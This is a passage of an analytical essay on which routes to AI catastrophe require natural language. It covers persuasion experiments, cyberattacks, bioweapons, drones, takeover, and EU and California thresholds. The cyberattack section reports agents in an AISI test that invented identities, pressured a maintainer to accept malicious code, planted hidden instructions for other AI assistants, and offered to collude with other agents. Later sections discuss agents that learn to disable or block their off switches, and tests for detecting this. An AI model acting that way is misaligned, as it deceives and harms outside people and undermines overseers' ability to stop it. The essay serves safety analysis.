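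*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on how well AI systems argue. Each of the 76,977 British adults who took part talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their view on one of 707 political issues. On a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, the average set-up moved people 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. Effects on well-known candidates may be smaller. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe a *Nature* study in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris.

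In the British experiments, extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to give facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, and the researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points. Persuasive models were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying doesn't seem to have been what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

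Harari assumes that AI systems are becoming better with words than people. That is now true of typed conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it 4.6 points more. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made a model write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The models' advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information they can supply.

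In a follow-up with the same people five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conversation with a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by an average of 19.7 percentage points in the larger of two studies, and by 23.7 points with the most effective strategy. Giving facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it was the best at changing opinions. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. Signing a petition also takes very little effort, so the result is weak evidence about whether a chatbot could get people to riot or support a coup.

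All these studies paid people to sit through a persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in something closer to ordinary use. The researchers gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot, which for some of them quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted. After eight weeks, this had shifted support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. The hidden campaign failed partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy, 40% of the targeted group never saw the subject mentioned. People in the targeted group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased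 and less willing to keep using it.

A rough calculation shows how far this is from Harari's scenario. Suppose one voter in twenty had an openly persuasive conversation that worked as well as the one in the American study:

0.05 × 21 points ≈ 1 point across all voters

If that effect faded as much as the British ones did, about 0.15 of a point would remain after several months. One point could decide a close election if the conversations took place just before the vote, but it wouldn't give anyone control of law, money and religion, and opponents could use chatbots too.

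The experiments leave some possibilities open. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their chatbot restrained, but a company could train a more forceful one. Nobody has measured the influence of an AI companion that someone has confided in for years, or tested whether a model could talk a general into disobeying orders, though both would still depend on language.

### Cyberattacks

An intruder has to learn about a target, find a way in, move from one computer to another, and then steal or destroy something. The way in may be a software flaw or an employee who falls for a trick. Tricking an employee is the only part of this that clearly requires natural language.

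Programs could find and exploit software flaws before language models could do it well. In 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which seven automated systems attacked and repaired unfamiliar programs without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then came last in a contest against human teams. DARPA had also made the task easier by building a simplified operating system for it.

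Language helps at nearly every step of a cyberattack, even when the attack itself consists of code, because real networks are full of manuals, error messages and notes between colleagues. A model trained only on code would still pick up some language, because code contains English in its comments and in the names programmers give to variables and functions.

Language models are now very capable cyberattackers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on simulated company networks. In April 2026, it reported that a model had completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two models had broken into a much better defended network in every completed run, using routes that the designers hadn't planted. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for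 the test. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). These models were trained extensively to carry out tasks as well as to predict text, so their success doesn't show how much language contributes.

An accident during AISI's testing shows more clearly what language adds. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge in July 2026, in which agents had open internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also planted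 hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants, and one left messages offering to work with other agents.

Hidden instructions like these make natural language a way to attack software as well as people. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, although in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and can't say how far the agents understood that the people were real.

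### Biological harm

To cause biological harm, someone has to obtain or design something dangerous, produce it in a laboratory and release it. If it is contagious, it then spreads on its own. Natural language plays no part in the spread, and it matters less and less for the design.

In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported the first complete virus genomes designed by AI. They used Evo, a family of models that learn from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Researchers call such systems "genome language models", but Evo learned no human language. The team tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, and Evo's developers had trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals or plants.

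The researchers, not Evo, chose which natural virus to start from, decided what counted as a good design, selected candidates and did the laboratory work. A person with bad intentions would have to do the same, which is a serious obstacle. Designing a dangerous human pathogen is also far harder than working from a small virus that infects bacteria.

Another 2025 study examined one of the barriers to misuse, the software that companies making DNA to order use to check orders for anything dangerous. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that this software often missed. They made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. They warned the companies before publishing, and updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

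Language models matter more for people who lack laboratory training. In the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical lab problems, OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Models have improved a great deal since then, but answering questions is still much easier than carrying out a long experiment, where some of the skill comes only with practice. Language models can also operate design tools for people who wouldn't know how to use them. A safeguard on the language model would stop those people, but it wouldn't stop an expert who used the design tool directly.

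### Weapons and infrastructure

An autonomous weapon has to reach an area, recognise a target and hit it, none of which needs language. Falcons and missiles steer towards moving targets with little foresight. Israel's Harpy, in use since the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, though it is unclear whether any attacked that way.

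The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that autonomous drones could kill on a huge scale because they don't need one operator each. A small group could launch as many as it could obtain. But if each drone killed one person, killing several million people would take several million drones. Ukraine made roughly two million in 2024, most of them for human pilots, so a state at war could build enough but a small group almost certainly couldn't. Producing and moving that many drones takes a large organisation, which language models could help to run, though people have long run armies and factories without AI.

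A system can also damage infrastructure without using language. A controller that sets the wrong pressure or speed can wreck a machine even if it has no information about what the machine is for. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site by changing their speed, and it deceived the operators without language by showing them normal readings. However, Stuxnet's makers had first studied the site in detail. Language models could make this preparation easier because they can read technical manuals. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

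### Catastrophe without an agent

Carlsmith's three conditions describe a system that seeks power for itself. A catastrophe may not require such a system, because a person can supply the planning and strategic awareness that an AI system lacks. This kind of catastrophe could happen sooner than an AI takeover because the AI system would not need to be as capable.

Misuse of AI is partly the old problem of powerful tools in bad hands, but software costs almost nothing to copy, and a general-purpose model can help with many kinds of attack. A person and an AI system together do form an agent that meets all three conditions, but they call for different defences than a model that meets the conditions on its own. Police can investigate a person, and a company can close that person's account, but neither measure would do much about a goal that a model had acquired in training.

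Some disasters need no hostile person either. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he and his superiors had believed the computer, a system that could neither plan nor speak might have started a nuclear war. In 1988, a student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer much faster than he had intended, and it disabled perhaps a tenth of the machines on the early internet. The program was out of control, though it could not understand what it was doing. A contagious virus is dangerous for much the same reason, since it can spread by copying itself, without any planning.

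Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies listen to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of that work, people could lose their influence even if no system ever tried to take it. This route depends heavily on language. Much of the work in offices, courts and governments is reading, writing and talking, so a world with excellent robots but no language models would still need human lawyers and officials.

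### Loss of control to a system that seeks power

A system without text could satisfy Carlsmith's first condition, advanced capability, because scientific research, engineering and military strategy all count, and parts of them need no words. AlphaZero already satisfies the second, agentic planning, but only within board games. The third, strategic awareness, is the obstacle, though a system might gain it in three ways without learning from text itself.

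An AI could learn to resist being stopped through practice, without language. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind put simple agents in a small grid where an interruption sometimes stopped them before they reached their goal. A button elsewhere in the grid disabled the interruption. One of the two learning methods they tested produced an agent that went to the button first. That agent had no language and probably no idea that somebody wanted to stop it.

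But the agent could learn this only because the researchers let it try over and over. Dreamer also needed the equivalent of weeks of play to find diamonds, in a game that starts again when the player dies. An AI system that tried to seize power in the real world and failed probably wouldn't get thousands more attempts. Developers could let it practise in a simulated society, but the characters would have to make promises, issue orders and change their minds realistically. Such characters are easiest to build today with language models, so the system would be learning from text indirectly.

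A system might also learn a good deal about physical power from video, which shows technicians unplugging machines and guards locking doors. Much institutional power is harder to see, because a judge signing an order to freeze a bank account looks like anyone else signing a paper. The homesigners' difficulty with false beliefs also suggests that some facts about people are hard to learn by observation, although a machine could watch far more people than any human could.

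Finally, developers could connect the planner to a language model, as they already do with robots and specialised programs. This is the most likely path because it is the cheapest. The planner would still have learned nothing from text, but the combined system would have the knowledge that the planner lacked.

A defender of the planning view could say that a system controlling an army of drones and the factories that supplied them wouldn't have to persuade anyone, so it wouldn't need much of this knowledge. However, people would first have to hand over the army and the factories, and the system would have to avoid alarming them until they had. Game-playing agents can bluff, but only in games they have practised many times. A text-free system could plausibly learn to stop people from using its off switch, but it is much harder to see how it could learn to outmanoeuvre a government.

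### The routes compared

The table covers what the AI system itself has to do. The entries for power-seeking are the least certain, because no system has sought power on a catastrophic scale.

| Route | Language required | Language helpful | Language irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass persuasion | Arguing with people | Holding attention, prompting action | Choosing which posts people see |
| Cyberattack | Deceiving staff by message or phone | Studying the target, finding flaws, moving through the network | Running and spreading the attack code |
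| Biological harm | None | Advising on laboratory work, operating design tools | Designing proteins and genomes |
| Autonomous weapons | None | Organising production and supply | Steering, recognising targets, striking |
| Damage to infrastructure | None | Learning how a plant works | Changing a machine's settings |
| Accident or runaway program | None | None | Misreading a sensor, making copies |
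| Gradual loss of human influence | Taking over work done in words | Coordinating other machines | Taking over physical work |
| Takeover by a power-seeking system | Persuading people and, probably, learning how institutions work | Making long plans | Controlling machines, resisting a familiar off switch |

Language matters most when a system pursues harm itself. When a person directs the harm, the system's knowledge of language mainly saves that person time or makes up for missing expertise, and a skilled biologist or an army can do without it. A system acting on its own has nobody to explain how banks and governments work, and it has to get people to do what it can't do itself. Keeping text out of AI systems would therefore make a takeover much harder but do little to stop a state from building autonomous weapons.

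Language can also prevent some directed harm. A language model can prompt the user for the purpose of a request and refuse it. A protein-design model receives a mathematical description of the desired molecule, which may look the same whether the user is working on a medicine or a poison.

Some cases fall between the two kinds of harm. In AISI's incident, people chose the goal, but the agent decided to invent false identities and pressure a stranger. Its instructions contained nothing malicious for a safeguard to block. The agent needed language to deceive and pressure people, and the maintainer stopped it by reading the code it had submitted.

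## How laws and safety tests treat AI without language

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models must document the training process, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Many developers would struggle to apply that definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a simpler test, which depends partly on language.

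### The European criterion

The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can either generate language, including speech and computer code, or produce images or video from text. Training a model with about a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes that much computing. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the threshold in the draft was ten times lower. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above the final threshold and another 126 that might be.

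The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". But the criterion depends only on what a model produces, not on what it was trained on. A model that only transcribes speech meets it, but a robot controller trained on text doesn't if it produces only movements.

The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A transcription model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations meets the criterion but isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe. In exceptional cases, a model that fails the criterion still counts as general-purpose because it is general and competent at many tasks. The table applies these rules to three systems, each trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The chatbot and the weather model closely follow the Commission's own examples, and the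 agent is hypothetical.

| System | Generates language? | Presumed general-purpose? | Result after exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | General-purpose |
| Weather model | No | No | Not general-purpose |
| World-model agent that plans but produces no text | No | No | Depends on whether it shows "significant generality" |

If the agent can run a warehouse, drive a lorry and repair a pump it has never seen before, it should qualify for the exception. But its developer would have to make that judgement first, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that "significant generality" remains undefined. The developer could also make the agent meet the criterion by accident, by letting users type a description and get a video of the scene, even though this would not improve the agent's planning.

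Failing to recognise a model as general-purpose matters more for the largest models. If a general-purpose model is trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, so its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission can also impose these duties on a smaller model if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. But the duties apply only to general-purpose models, so they might not be applied to an agent trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations if nobody had recognised it as general-purpose.

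The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still lists 10<sup>23</sup> operations and the ability to generate language among the criteria. The amendment mainly affected another part of the Act, which regulates AI systems by what people use them for. Those rules will cover many controllers in critical infrastructure, whether or not they use words, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027. The Act doesn't apply to systems made only for military use, which leaves out most autonomous weapons. The EU has begun enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

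### Thresholds that ignore language

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, concerns "foundation models". According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the law defines these as models trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition does not mention language. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that the law regulates companies that develop such models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

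The law's definition of catastrophe doesn't depend on language either. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the definition covers foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One scenario is a model evading its developer's control, which an agent without language might do.

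The hypothetical agent could fit California's definition, but it would need a hundred times as much computing to reach the threshold. In practice the law applies mainly to language models, because developers have used that much computing on little else. It may miss some leading language models too. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. California's legislators had found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

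The United States briefly had a separate threshold for models that learn from biology. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it set the line at 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower, since such a model could be dangerous without being large or general. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a genome model whose largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters:

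6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is more than 20 times the revoked threshold but about 2% of California's. Evo 2 wouldn't meet the European criterion either, because the Commission counts computer code as text but doesn't list DNA.

Some AI developers are discussing a limit that would depend entirely on language. In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures and discussed the measure's drawbacks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

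Researchers often express loss as perplexity. If a model always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and better models have lower perplexity. A Go program has no perplexity. The loss of a model that predicts video measures errors in pictures, so nobody could compare it with a limit set for text. As Kaplan notes, pretraining loss also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which does much to turn a text predictor into a capable agent.

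### Safety tests that need a conversation

Developers' safety frameworks tend to define dangerous capabilities by the harm they could do, and most of those harms don't have to involve language. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical training create and use weapons of mass destruction. Developers disagree about whether to track persuasion, the one harm that clearly involves language. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking it in its framework, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

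The tests depend on language much more than the definitions do. In the Forum's example of a biological weapons test, novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. The test works only if novices can ask the model for help.

Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons in 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company now considers only whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. He finds this a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering nothing else. A design model could also be dangerous by letting experts do something that no expert could do before.

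Some safety tests would work on any AI system. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic judged whether its models could automate AI research partly by watching for signs that its own research was speeding up. This method would work even if the system doing the research couldn't talk. Most other tests would have to be replaced for systems without language.

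| Test for a language model | Why it needs language | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about virology or hacking | The model has to read and answer them | Measure what the system can design or do, using harmless stand-ins |
| Novices working with and without the model | They have to ask it for help | Compare experts with and without the tool |
| Fictional emails that give it a reason to misbehave | It has to understand the story | Put the temptation in a simulated place, such as an off switch within reach |
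| Reading its reasoning | It has to reason in words | Find its plan with probes, alter the plan and see whether its behaviour changes |
| Harmful requests it should refuse | It has to understand what the user wants | Check who is using the system and screen what it produces |

Probes may work less well on a large agent than they did on the small Sokoban networks. Most of the other replacements are slower and more expensive than the existing tests. A developer can ask a chatbot thousands of questions in an afternoon, but a laboratory may have to make a protein to find out what it does.

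### Borrowing methods from animal research

Animal researchers have long had to test subjects they can't interview. Voudouris and colleagues argue that AI researchers should borrow methods from animal research to avoid overestimating or underestimating a system's abilities.

Suppose an agent in a simulated warehouse pushes a crate in front of the button that switches it off. It may be trying to stay on. But that wall may also be a convenient place for crates, or the agent may have learned by trial and error that it earns more reward when a crate stands there. Testers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

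- They disconnect the button and let the agent see that pressing it does nothing.
- They swap the button for an identical one that turns on a light.
- They start switching the agent off in a new way, by pulling a cable, and count only its first response.

If the agent blocks a working button in 18 of 20 trials and a disconnected one in 17, it probably puts crates there whether or not the button works. If it blocks the disconnected button only twice, the button's effect must influence where it puts them. Mulcahy and Call used the same logic when they checked whether apes would carry a tool they had no use for. The agent could still have learned about that one button through practice, so the cable is the best test of whether it can recognise an unfamiliar threat to its plans.

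Testers also have to look for cues they didn't mean to give. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse Clever Hans was relying on such cues by having people ask him questions whose answers they didn't know. If an agent leaves the button alone only in rooms with the plain grey floor that testers always use, its good behaviour there is poor evidence of what it would do in a real warehouse.

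Animal researchers usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the results. Safety testers can't stop there, because an agent that blocks its off switch out of habit is still hard to turn off. They need the explanation mainly to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. If the switch is moved, an agent acting out of habit may no longer block it, but one that understands what the switch does will probably find it again.

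An AI can also fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. Language models used to do badly at sums such as 100100100 + 999999, often because they received common groups of digits as single units, according to Voudouris and colleagues. When researchers reduced that problem, the models did much better. An agent without language might similarly fail because the camera angle is unfamiliar or a picture of the goal leaves out something important.

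An AI system might also fail a test because it runs out of time. AISI found that AI agents need more computation for longer tasks, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first and can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI's data came from language models, but a planner that searches through options could fail for the same reason. Before concluding that a system can't plan, testers should give it more time, present the goal in other ways and try several kinds of task.

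### Is language a good shortcut?

The European criterion has several advantages for finding general-purpose models. Developers know whether their model produces text, and regulators can check in minutes. The criterion also fits the evidence so far, since every system that can do a very wide range of tasks has learned from text. If it wrongly includes a narrow model, the developer can point this out and at worst has to do some unnecessary paperwork.

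When the criterion wrongly leaves a model out, nobody has to document the model or tell the authorities about it. This hardly matters while systems without language remain narrow. But if a company like Ineffable Intelligence builds a general agent without text, the criterion will leave it out, and regulators will get no warning when they most need one.

A rough calculation shows when a model without language is worth examining anyway. Suppose an examination costs $1 million and would prevent half of the disasters that such models would otherwise cause. If a disaster costs $1 billion, the amount of property damage in California's law, the examination is worthwhile when:

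chance of disaster × 0.5 × $1 billion > $1 million

The chance therefore has to be above one in 500. A weather model's chance is almost certainly lower than that, so the Commission is right to leave it out. An agent that controls a chemical plant and makes its own plans in unfamiliar situations could well exceed the threshold. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, a chance of one in 500,000 would be enough, but nobody can reliably estimate probabilities that small.

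Regulators could keep the language criterion and add another for large models that choose actions in many kinds of environment. The added criterion would cover the hypothetical agent even though it produces no text, and weather models would remain exempt because they choose no actions. The European Commission plans to keep looking for other measures of generality and may use benchmarks. Neither criterion would cover a genome model that can do only one dangerous thing. Governments would need a separate threshold for such a model, like the one in Biden's order, or rules for the companies that make DNA.
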